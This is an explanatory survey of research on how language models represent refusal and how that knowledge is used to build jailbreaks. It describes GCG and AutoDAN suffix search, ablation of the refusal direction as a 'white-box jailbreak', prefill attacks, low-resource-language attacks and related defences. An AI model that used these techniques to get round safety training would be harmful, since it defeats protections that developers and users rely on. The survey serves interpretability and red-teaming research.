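# Jailbreaks designed from knowledge of how language models refuse

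## What is refusal, and what does it mean to design a jailbreak from a model's internals?

Refusal is when a chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude declines a request it treats as harmful. Developers train models to do this. A jailbreak is an input, or a change made inside the model, that makes the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, and since at least 2023 programs have searched for them automatically. Neither approach requires knowing how refusal works. Newer research tries to explain it by examining models whose internal numbers researchers can read and looking for the signals that lead to a refusal. Some researchers then use what they find to build stronger jailbreaks or models that are harder to jailbreak.

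In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, for three benefits of yoga for physical health, and it listed them. When they strengthened one internal signal and asked again, the model refused on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. If a developer made that behaviour permanent by training a model to refuse all questions about yoga, getting yoga tips out of it would be a jailbreak in every technical respect, even though the tips are harmless.

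### How developers train a model to refuse

A language model is first trained to predict text, with no particular training to refuse requests. Developers add refusal later, in post-training. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which is training by imitation. The developer collects requests paired with the replies the model should give, including harmful requests paired with polite refusals, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) until those replies become more probable. For the yoga-refusing model, the extra pairs would be yoga questions followed by apologies. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites 2023 work by Bianchi and colleagues in which making refusals about 5% of the training pairs was often enough to get safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts.

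There are other ways to do it. In preference training the developer supplies a better and a worse reply to the same request, and training pushes the model towards the better one. In reasoning-based training the model learns to write out why a request is or isn't acceptable before it answers. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, applied all three methods to the same base models, on closely related though not identical data. They then tried harmful requests, most of them in some disguise, and also harmless requests worded to look dangerous. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the results were:

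| Safety training | Harmful requests that got through | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Imitation | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Reasoning | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Preference | 1.2% | 34.4% |

Every method worked to some degree, but each also made the model refuse some harmless requests, like a milder version of the yoga-refusing model. How often this happened varied, and a Gemma model trained on reasoning refused only 0.8% of the harmless requests. The low figures in the middle column can also change with the prompts used. On a larger set of adversarial prompts, the preference-trained Llama still complied with 21.8%.

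Safety training is added to an existing base model and may leave some of that model's unsafe behaviours in place. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) found that models trained on a stronger model's written safety reasoning can learn its reasoning patterns and still keep unsafe behaviours from their base model.

Refusal is also no longer always yes-or-no. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes how the company changed its training for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The older training taught a model to either comply fully or refuse, depending on the prompt. The new training penalises unsafe content in the reply, more heavily for more severe violations, and otherwise rewards helpfulness, so the model can give a partial or high-level answer. The thirteen open models that Arditi and colleagues examined all predate this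 change, so a yes-or-no refusal signal may describe newer models less completely.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token of the yoga question into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). Each layer computes something and adds the result to the list. The running total for a token is its residual stream, and the value of that total at a given layer is the token's activation there. Writing $x_i^{(l)}$ for the activation of token $i$ as it enters layer $l$,

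$$x_i^{(l+1)} = x_i^{(l)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $m$ comes from a small network that works on each token separately, and $a$ comes from attention, the only part of the model that moves information between tokens. Attention consists of many heads working in parallel. Each head reads something from the residual stream of one token and writes it into the stream of a later one. In the yoga question, a head might carry the fact that the topic is yoga forward to the end of the sentence.

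*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Later layers read what earlier layers wrote, which stays there unless another layer removes it. If a model records "this is a request to decline" as a consistent shift in the stream's numbers, a researcher can measure the shift, add to it or subtract it. The signal in the yoga experiment, the refusal direction, was a shift of this kind.

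Before a question reaches the model, software wraps it in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. The markers after the question are the same whether someone asks about yoga or explosives. But because they come last, attention heads can bring information from the whole question to them, and the model computes the first token of its reply at the last marker. Arditi and colleagues took their measurements at these markers. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) traced the effect of adversarial suffixes (short machine-found strings that an attacker appends to a request) to the same few tokens.

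### What the attacker can reach

Seeing any of this requires access to the model's internals. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and black-box when the attacker can send queries but has little or no other knowledge of the system. In research on language models, white-box usually means only that the attacker has the weights and can therefore compute every activation. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access, unlike someone using a company's chatbot.

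An attacker who can't see a closed model's internals can use a surrogate, developing the attack on an open model, whose internals are visible, and then trying the finished text on the closed one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this a transfer attack, and calls an attack built on the target itself a direct attack. The best-known demonstration of transfer is in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Andy Zou and colleagues. They optimised a suffix on two open models, Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, and it also drew objectionable content from the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude at the time. If attacks don't transfer this way, knowledge of a model's internals helps only people who attack models they are already running themselves.

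### How automated search works

That suffix came from a loop that most automated jailbreaks share: propose a change to the prompt, score the result, keep the best version, and repeat. For the yoga-refusing model, the attacker adds arbitrary tokens after the yoga question, and the program varies them. After each change, it checks whether the model has become more likely to open its reply with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, here are three benefits", and keeps the change if so.

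Zou and colleagues called their version Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. The gradient estimates which token substitutions would improve the score, so the program doesn't have to try them blindly. It is computed using the model's own weights, so GCG needs white-box access to some model. "Greedy" means the program takes the best available change each round without planning ahead. The suffixes it finds are mostly gibberish. AutoDAN, also from 2023, instead keeps a population of readable prompts, recombines and mutates them, and carries the best-scoring ones into the next generation. Because its prompts are readable, they get past filters that flag improbable text.

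GCG uses a model's internals without any understanding of them. It computes a gradient through every layer, but its score depends only on the opening words of the reply, which is a rough stand-in for what the attacker wants. Ben-Tov and colleagues recorded attacks in which the model opened with an offer to help and then declined anyway. An attacker who knew which internal signal produces the refusal could add that signal to the score or use it in place of the opening words.

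### Who decides that an attack worked

The score inside the loop is not the verdict on the attack. For that, researchers run the finished attack on a set of harmful requests and have a judge, human or automated, rule on the replies. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the judge rules that the attack worked. With $n$ requests $q_i$, up to $K$ replies $y_{it}$ to each, and a judge $J$ that returns 1 for success,

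$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\,J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for some } t \le K\,\right]$$

The formula comes from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), and both $J$ and $K$ matter a great deal. The simplest judge counts an attack as a success if the reply contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. By that rule, an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic succeeded in 144 of 150 cases across three open models. When a language model judged the replies using a written rubric for whether they were specific and convincing answers, only 4 of the 150 counted as successes. The researchers also read one model's replies and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. In the yoga example, the equivalent reply would be just "three benefits of yoga for physical health", which the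 first judge would count as a success even though it gives no yoga tips.

The search methods' scores depend just as much on how success is judged. GCG against Llama 2 scored 34% by refusal phrases, 4% by a trained classifier and 18% by the rubric. AutoDAN against Vicuna scored 100%, 4% and 64% on the same three measures. The rubric scores can't be treated as ground truth either, since nobody had checked the rubric judge against human labels in this setting.

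With $K = 90$ independent attempts, an attack that has a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, 100 times each, without a jailbreak. By the rubric, half of the requests got at least one successful reply, and by an informal reading by hand, about 42% did.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges that researchers commonly use with human labels. The best, JADES, agreed with the humans on 92.3% of replies in one dataset and misclassified 5.8% of the failures as successes. JADES's own developers built that dataset, which could have favored it, but JADES also came first on a dataset from a rival group. The second dataset excluded plain refusals, leaving only the harder cases. There, more than a third of the replies that the JailbreakBench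 judge labeled successes were failures according to the human labels, an error that makes attacks look stronger than they are.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and each measures it validly. A best-of-many rate and a single-attempt rate estimate different quantities, so they are not comparable, however good the judge. For jailbreaks built on internal findings, a high success rate is weak evidence on its own. The useful comparison is with an unguided attack on the same model, using the same requests, number of attempts and judge.

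### Three uses of an internal finding

Researchers can use a finding about refusal to explain an attack that has already worked. For example, they can run the yoga-refusing model on the question alone, then with a successful suffix added, and compare the activations. If the refusal signal is strong in the first run and faint in the second, they have learned something about why the suffix works, but they have not designed a new attack.

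They can also add the signal to a search's score, so that the search favours suffixes that weaken it. The resulting suffix is still ordinary text, so anyone can paste it into a closed chatbot, though it may fail there.

They can also intervene on the model directly, changing its activations or weights while leaving the prompt alone. The yoga experiment was an intervention that produced refusal. When Arditi and colleagues removed the same signal instead of adding it, their models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. They call a permanent version of this edit a white-box jailbreak, although NIST's definition of a jailbreak covers only prompting. Even a very effective intervention is useless to someone who has only a chat window, so its success rate shouldn't count as evidence about attacks on closed models.

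Ben-Tov and colleagues used the same finding to strengthen an attack and to defend against it. They identified a mechanism that explains why some GCG suffixes work on many requests and others on few. Using this mechanism to guide the search produced suffixes that worked on up to five times as many requests, with no extra computation. Dampening it inside the model at least halved the attack's success and did little harm to the model's usefulness. These results cover one family of attacks on small open models.

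The central question about this research is whether such findings mainly help attackers find jailbreaks or help defenders harden models, and two figures like these can't settle it. An attacker who can already get through by rephrasing a request gains little from a better suffix. How much defenders gain depends on how well the defence works once attackers know about it and design around it.

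## How is refusal represented inside a language model?

The signal in the yoga experiment is a direction in activation space. An activation often has a few thousand numbers, so a researcher can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a consistent shift in the numbers as an arrow. To find the arrow for refusal, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on harmful and harmless requests, averaged the activations within each group and subtracted one average from the other:

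$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Averaging cancels most of what is specific to any one request, such as its topic or length, and leaves what generally separates harmful requests from harmless ones. This difference is called the refusal direction because changing it affects whether the model refuses. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent harm or danger, or nothing that has a simple name.

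### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the average activation was (4, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (3, 0), and scaling that to length one gives the refusal direction, (1, 0). This direction points along the first axis, so the first number of any activation measures how much of the refusal direction it contains. The second number might represent something unrelated, such as the language of the request.

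To induce refusal, a researcher adds the difference. A yoga question at (0.5, 2) moves to (3.5, 2), where harmful requests usually lie. To suppress refusal, the researcher removes the direction altogether, which is a form of ablation (taking out one component of a model's computation to see what depends on it). With $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ for the direction scaled to length one, an activation $\mathbf{x}$ becomes

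$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\hat{\mathbf{r}} \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

For a harmful request at (3.5, 2), the part along the refusal direction is 3.5, and subtracting it leaves (0, 2). The second number doesn't change, so in principle the model keeps everything else it had computed about the request.

But the average harmless request has a first number of 1, and the ablated request now has 0. Ablation has moved it past the harmless requests, possibly into a region that the model never reaches in normal use. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, encountered this with Llama 3 8B, whose harmless requests don't centre near zero along the refusal direction. In small early experiments, setting the value along that direction to zero made the model perform markedly worse. They also point out that overshooting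 needn't stop the model from refusing. Their correction replaces the zero with the average harmless value, which gives (1, 2) in the example.

In Gemma 2B the harmless requests are closer to zero, and Yu and colleagues suggest that this may be why Arditi and colleagues reported no such damage. That can't be the whole explanation, because Arditi and colleagues also tested Llama 3, and the 70B version scored 79.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, before they removed the direction and 79.8% after. The two teams computed and removed the direction somewhat differently, which may explain the rest of the difference.

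### Removing and adding the direction

Any two groups of requests have different averages, so even questions about yoga and questions about tax would give a direction, though nobody would expect it to control much. To show that refusal depends on the direction between harmful and harmless requests, Arditi and colleagues needed to change it and watch what the model did. If removing the direction stops the model from refusing, the model needs it in order to refuse. If adding the direction makes the model refuse a harmless request, the direction is enough to cause refusal.

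The researchers tested removing and adding the refusal direction in thirteen open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Unmodified, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction removed, they refused far fewer, and a separate classifier rated many of the replies unsafe, which showed that the models were doing more than dropping apologetic phrases. With the direction added, they refused harmless requests. The pattern held whether or not the developers had used preference training.

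A model too damaged to form a refusal would also pass the removal test, so Arditi and colleagues compared scores on general benchmarks before and after the removal. Most models' scores on knowledge, science and arithmetic questions barely changed, but the largest model in each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. This drop isn't very surprising, because some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to what models learn to refuse.

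Removing the refusal direction has damaged some models more than others. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports small tests on "student" models, which learn by imitating a larger model. Removing the direction from a Llama student lowered the attack success rate. This doesn't show that the model became safer, because 9 of its 40 replies had become repetitive or off-topic, compared with 1 of 40 before. The Gemma and Qwen students complied more often, as expected. The effect of removing the direction is hard to interpret unless someone has checked that the replies still make sense.

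Arditi and colleagues give strong evidence that one direction is enough to control refusal in the models they tested. They describe this result as an existence proof and don't claim that it extends to the largest proprietary models. The "single" in their title could also mean that only one such direction exists, which their tests don't show.

### Is there only one?

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for other refusal directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. Instead of averaging activations, they used a program to search for directions that stop refusals when removed and cause them when added, while leaving replies to harmless requests alone. The direction it found controlled refusal about as well as the averaged one, or better, and removing it did less damage to the model's other behavior. In Gemma 2 2B, removing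 the averaged direction cut the TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing the searched one cut it to 51.4. Across models, the loss was about 40% smaller with the searched direction. The averaged direction therefore seems to carry some things besides refusal.

The search also turned up whole regions of directions that work. Suppose that in the two-dimensional example both (1, 0) and (0, 1) controlled refusal, and so did (1, 1), (2, 1) and every other mixture with no negative weights. The working directions would fill the quarter of the plane between the two axes. Wollschläger and colleagues call the general version of this a concept cone:

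$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \mathbf{b}_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{\mathbf{0}\}$$

where the $\mathbf{b}_i$ are perpendicular directions, each of which controls refusal by itself. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. The weakest directions inside a cone got worse as its dimension rose, and they did so faster in small models. One plausible reason is room: an activation in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen has 5,120 numbers, against 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one.

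Removing just one direction can switch refusal off, which is odd if several perpendicular directions control it. At the layer where the removal happens, removing (1, 0) from an activation doesn't change how much of (0, 1) it contains. But later layers combine the numbers in nonlinear ways, and when Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other weakened in those layers. Perpendicular directions can therefore belong to the same mechanism.

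They then set a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the other at its normal strength in every layer. They found several refusal directions that met this condition, though each additional one was less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, it took four of them together to beat the averaged direction. Removing several averaged directions at once brought no such gain, which suggests that the independent directions capture different parts of refusal. It is uncertain how different these parts are, since every search aimed at the same target replies.

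### Different kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for reasons other than harm. A user may ask for something the model can't do, leave out necessary information, or ask about an experience the model can't have had, such as eating breakfast. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) assembled 11 sets of requests covering these cases and several kinds of safety refusal. They computed a direction for each set in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

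The directions differed a good deal. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. In Gemma 2 9B, typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to directions for other categories, such as incomplete requests.

However, adding almost any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together until the models refused nearly everything. The wording of the replies varied. The direction from questions that treat the model as a person produced replies about not being human, the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and the safety ones produced replies about harm and illegality. One exception, shown in the paper's figures, is that the direction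 from incomplete requests left Qwen's refusals at about their starting rate. The similarity also means less once every direction has pushed refusals close to 100%, because differences between directions can no longer show.

Removal gave a different picture. Joad and colleagues took requests that the models normally refused and counted how many they stopped refusing:

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
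|---|---|---|---|
| From one category (range over 11) | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0–14.1% |
| From a mixture of all 11 | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Two made-up directions show how both results can hold. In this example, the first number of an activation drives refusal, the second affects only its style, and two kinds of refusal have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, yet adding either one raises the first number by the same amount, so refusals rise equally and only their style differs. Removing (1, 1) from a request whose activation is (1, −1) changes nothing, because the activation has no component in that direction, so the model still refuses. Removing the average of the two directions, (1, 0), removes the part that drives refusal from both.

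Joad and colleagues find something like this using sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express an activation as a sum of a few recognisable features. Some features recur across the kinds of refusal, and many others belong to one style or subject. They also report that refusals in the safety categories collapsed when they removed a direction taken from safety refusals. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where no single category's direction undid more than 14.1% of refusals in Gemma. Both could be true only if safety requests were a small part of the pooled set.

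A model can also refuse because someone instructed it to. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, compared this with refusal from safety training in a Llama and a Qwen model. One direction was enough to control safety refusals, and adding up to four more improved control very little. Different statistical methods gave distinct directions that worked about equally well. Then they told the models to refuse every request and asked harmless questions, such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion. Even removing five directions did not restore normal answers. Llama went on refusing, and Qwen's replies became incoherent.

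The safety direction also had little influence on these instructed refusals, so a model that turns down yoga questions because its operator told it to would probably keep doing so with the safety direction removed. This is provisional because only two models were tested, but it narrows the meaning of "the refusal direction". One direction is enough to control refusals that come from safety training, and several others would also work. Refusals with other causes may need more than one direction, or this method may not control them at all.

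### Harmfulness and refusal

The model refuses nearly every request in the harmful group and answers nearly every request in the harmless group. The difference between the averages could therefore reflect the harmfulness of the request, the coming refusal, or both. To tell these apart, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused, all in plain wording with no jailbreak.

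The researchers read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last marker of the chat template, just before the reply begins. At the end of the request, harmful requests tended to group together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the last marker, requests grouped by whether the model refused them, and accepted harmful requests lay closer to accepted harmless ones. The researchers chose these two places because models refused much less often when the closing markers were missing, which suggests that refusal takes shape at those markers.

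Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the end of the request, using the same method as for a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone can't distinguish them.

The researchers therefore changed the question. They described a user's request to the model and asked whether it could cause harm, to be answered with "Certainly" or "No". A model that recognises a harmful request should now answer with an agreeable word, the opposite of how it would normally begin its reply. Their presentation gives these examples:

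| Change to the activations | User wants to make a cake | User wants to make a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Certainly |
| Harmfulness direction added | Certainly | |
| Harmfulness direction reversed | | No |
| Refusal direction added | No | No |

Zhao and colleagues take the last row to mean that the refusal direction triggers words of refusal without changing how the model assesses the request. The cake example doesn't show that the assessment stays the same. The direction pushes the model towards "No" for the bomb, and if it does so for any question, the model would answer "No" for the cake even if its assessment had changed. The harmfulness rows are better evidence because adding the harmfulness direction produced "Certainly", which a general push towards words of refusal would not do.

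A reader of the blog version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raised a related objection: answering "No" to a question isn't refusing to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may well be shallow and work by triggering refusal words. They said it remains an interesting question whether models represent the act of declining itself. If models don't, the direction Arditi and colleagues found controls how replies begin more than it represents a decision to refuse.

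*HARC* (2026) also starts from the finding that the harmfulness and refusal signals are separable, and presents a method for training models so that the two move together. Zhao and colleagues add that harmfulness directions vary with the type of risk, while refusal directions are more alike across types. Because the signals are separable, an attacker can suppress the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal remains, and Zhao and colleagues found some jailbreaks that work this way.

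### Where the direction comes from

If the refusal direction mainly makes refusal words more likely, then the refusals in the training data may have shaped it. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) examined this in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model whose developers released checkpoints from several stages of training. The base checkpoint rarely refused, and removing its supposed refusal direction had almost no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of 60 harmful requests and had a working refusal direction. Removing the direction reduced refusals more effectively in later checkpoints, though the direction changed little.

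OLMo may not be typical in starting with so little refusal. Joad and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kissane and colleagues in which base models already refused a substantial share of requests, and refusal directions from their chat versions also worked in the base models. Safety training may have strengthened refusal that was already present in those models.

Labunets's explanation for OLMo concerns the first word of a refusal. Each token in a model's vocabulary has a vector $\mathbf{w}$, and the model scores a token as the next word by comparing that vector with its final activation. Suppose training example $i$ has a refusal beginning with token $r_i$. The gradient of the training loss on that first token, at the final activation, is

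$$\mathbf{g}_i = -\mathbf{w}_{r_i} + W\mathbf{p}_i$$

where $W\mathbf{p}_i$ is the average of all the token vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them. Training moves the activation against the gradient, and so towards $\mathbf{w}_{r_i}$. If every refusal in the data begins with "I", as in "I'm sorry", every harmful request gets pulled towards the same vector, whether it concerns fraud or explosives.

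To measure how concentrated such pulls are, Labunets uses stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that matter in a set of vectors. For opening tokens, it is one divided by the share of refusals that use the most common opening. If all refusals start the same way, the stable rank is 1. If four openings are used equally, it is 4, but if one of the four accounts for 70% of refusals, it is only about 1.4. Labunets found values of around 1 to 3 for the activations of 60 harmful requests, measured from the harmless average, and similar values for simulated training steps. The main axis of those steps matched the refusal direction only moderately, with an average cosine similarity of 0.56, so first words explain part of the direction but leave much of it unexplained.

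Labunets tested the idea more directly in a small experiment, training copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The copies learned refusals with between 1 and 16 different first tokens, and were compared once each refused at least 60% of the time. With more varied first tokens, the activations spread over more directions, and removing a single direction undid less of the refusal. Since the questions were harmless, the effect doesn't depend on harmful content.

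This makes it likely that a single strong refusal direction is partly a product of repetitive training data, at least in one small model. Varied refusal openings might still not protect a model. Labunets tested only the removal of one direction, not attacks on several, and considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence.

### What a probe can read and what the model uses

Much research on refusal relies on probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from activations. A probe that separates harmful from harmless requests shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. If harmful requests in the two-dimensional example averaged (4, 3) instead, and harmless ones still averaged (1, 1), a probe could classify requests by the second number alone. But if no later layer uses that number when producing a refusal, removing it would not change the model's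 behaviour.

Interventions get closer to what the model uses, but adding a direction can cause refusals even if ordinary requests never activate it. Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether text alone could affect one of their independent directions by optimising suffixes to weaken it. The suffixes did weaken it, and they jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction directly. The search also rewarded replies that opened agreeably, so weakening the direction may not account for all of the jailbreaks.

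The harmfulness signal can sometimes be detected in a model even when it doesn't have its usual effect. Adding the signal to an intact model causes refusals. But when Zhao and colleagues examined models that had been fine-tuned to accept harmful requests, they found the signal almost unchanged.

Something similar can happen without any tampering when the request is in a language that is scarce in the training data. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) translated harmful requests into 17 other languages, grouped by how much training data exists for them. With plain translation, Llama 3.1 8B complied about 8% of the time in the best-resourced group, which includes English, and over 70% of the time in the two least-resourced groups. In the better-resourced of those two (Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili), probes still separated harmful from harmless requests well, scoring at least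 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Yoruba and Zulu, the probes fell almost to guessing in the later layers, so the information about whether a request is harmful seems to be missing there.

Wang et al. (2025), in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that a refusal direction computed in one safety-aligned language works in others. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that in languages such as Turkish, the model represents a request's harmfulness, but too little of that signal reaches the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. The probe scores are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Each harmless request was a harmful one with the offending phrase replaced, so a probe might be detecting particular words rather than harmfulness in general. A more direct test would be to strengthen the harmfulness signal in those languages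 and check whether refusals return.

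## What changes inside a model when a jailbreak succeeds?

Suppose a model that refuses questions about yoga gives tips when the question is placed inside a story. Researchers have three competing explanations for what happens inside the model. The model may no longer detect that the question is about yoga, so nothing triggers a refusal. It may detect the topic, but without this triggering a refusal. Or the refusal signal may appear only after the model has started listing tips, too late to change the answer.

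A defence that monitors the harmfulness signal in the prompt can catch an attack only if the attack leaves that signal in place.

### Does the harmfulness signal fall?

In a second 2023 paper, Zou and colleagues found that Vicuna still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones during successful jailbreaks, but they tested only two kinds of jailbreak. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024, published at the EACL conference in 2026), Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery tested 25 kinds on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They had ChatGPT rewrite each of 352 harmful requests as a harmless one in mostly the same words, and computed a harmfulness direction from the pairs. They then compared the strength of the harmfulness signal at the end of each prompt with and without the jailbreak.

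Successful jailbreaks lowered the signal in most of the models, strongly in Vicuna 13B and much less in MPT 7B. The size of the drop doesn't fully explain their success, because the attacks that lowered the signal most didn't work best. The two with the largest drops both hide the request among innocent writing tasks. On Vicuna 13B, one succeeded 79% of the time and the other 33%. A persona attack on Qwen succeeded 97% of the time with a smaller drop. The signal might only need to fall below some threshold, after which a further drop makes no difference, but the study doesn't test this.

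It is also unclear how much of the drop reflects harmfulness rather than refusal, because Ball and colleagues took their main reading at the marker that ends the user's turn, close to where other researchers read the refusal direction. When they averaged over the whole prompt instead, the drops were smaller in every model except MPT, but they reached similar conclusions. They call this part of their evidence correlational.

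Another part of the study is causal. For each kind of jailbreak $j$, they computed a "jailbreak vector", the average change that the jailbreak makes to the activations of the requests $q$ in a set $D$:

$$\mathbf{v}_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q \in D}\left(\mathbf{a}_{j(q)} - \mathbf{a}_{q}\right)$$

They then subtracted these vectors while the model processed jailbreaks that had previously worked. Average success fell from 100% to under 14% with every vector, while a random vector of the same length left it at 57–71%. A vector computed from GCG's gibberish suffixes stopped attacks written in plain language. The attacks therefore share something that helps them succeed, but it may not be a loss of harmfulness, because a jailbreak vector contains everything the jailbreak changes on average, including the style of the prompt.

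### Readings from different layers

In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on each layer of five Llama and Vicuna models and gave the models seven kinds of jailbreak. In the early layers, the probes classified most of the jailbreaks as safe. These early-layer results are weak evidence, because in Llama 2 7B the probes didn't approach 99% accuracy on ordinary requests until about the middle layers.

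The late layers of that model still represented attacks as safe when they nested the request in fiction or recast it as a task such as completing code. They represented prompts that a search program had evolved, or that other language models had rewritten, as harmful, even though those prompts had worked. So the first explanation fits some successful attacks on this model but not others.

He and colleagues also looked for attention heads whose output pushes the next word towards refusal or agreement. They picked one head of each kind in each model, and conclude that all seven attacks weaken the refusal head and strengthen the agreement head. Their figures support the claim about agreement better than the one about refusal. In Vicuna 7B, four of the seven attacks left the refusal head within about 1% of its level on plain harmful requests.

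The safer the probe scored a jailbreak, the further the two heads had shifted towards agreement, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 across the five models. But the researchers had used the probe's own direction to choose the words that defined refusal and agreement, so the two measures were related from the start. The correlations also can't show whether either change caused the other.

Some of the successful replies opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer. In one example, the refusal signal was strong for the first few words and then faded. This is nearly the reverse of the third explanation, since the refusal came in time but didn't last.

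### Three attack families compared

Neither study measured harmfulness and refusal as separate signals. *HARC* does this for three attacks from different families, with readings from the same two places that Zhao and colleagues used. In Llama 3.1 8B, the successful attacks gave this pattern:

| Prompt | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Present | Present |
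| Persona framing | Present | Suppressed |
| Rewriting in innocent-sounding terms | Lower than for harmless requests | Present |
| Obfuscation as code | About as for harmless requests | About as for harmless requests |

The second explanation predicts the persona result, and the first predicts the code result. The rewriting result is odd because the prompts activated the refusal direction and still worked. If that direction controls refusal, the model should have refused them. *HARC* doesn't resolve this, and its summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction contradicts its own measurement.

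The pattern was less clear in Qwen 2.5 7B. Persona framing and rewriting each left both signals at moderate to high levels, and only code obfuscation produced results similar to those in Llama. Because the study tested one attack per family on two models, its measurements are stronger evidence that attacks differ than of how each family behaves in general.

*HARC* also reports that both signals were strong again while the models wrote their answers to the persona and rewriting attacks. For code obfuscation, the signals were weaker but still distinguishable from those for harmless requests. The paper concludes that the refusal signal returns too late to redirect an answer that the prompt has already led the model to begin. It cites earlier work for this conclusion but doesn't test the timing itself. The paper also takes each reading at the point in the reply where the signal peaked for that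 kind of prompt, which makes a signal easier to find.

### When the attack leaves the request alone

A prefill attack tests the timing more directly. Without disguising the request, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply in an agreeable tone, and the model continues from there. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) tried this on four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Refusal rates for harmful requests fell from 63–100% to 5% or less. The models that still refused anything did so too rarely for their refusals to separate harmful requests from harmless ones better than chance.

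A probe nevertheless gave the requests that the models now answered average harmfulness scores of 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is the maximum. In the smallest model, harmless requests averaged about 0.06. The high scores support the second explanation less strongly than they seem to, because they could not have fallen. The probe reads the last token of the prompt, and in these models information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so nothing in the reply can change the reading. Kwon acknowledges this. The result shows only that a strong harmfulness signal in the prompt wasn't enough to prevent compliance.

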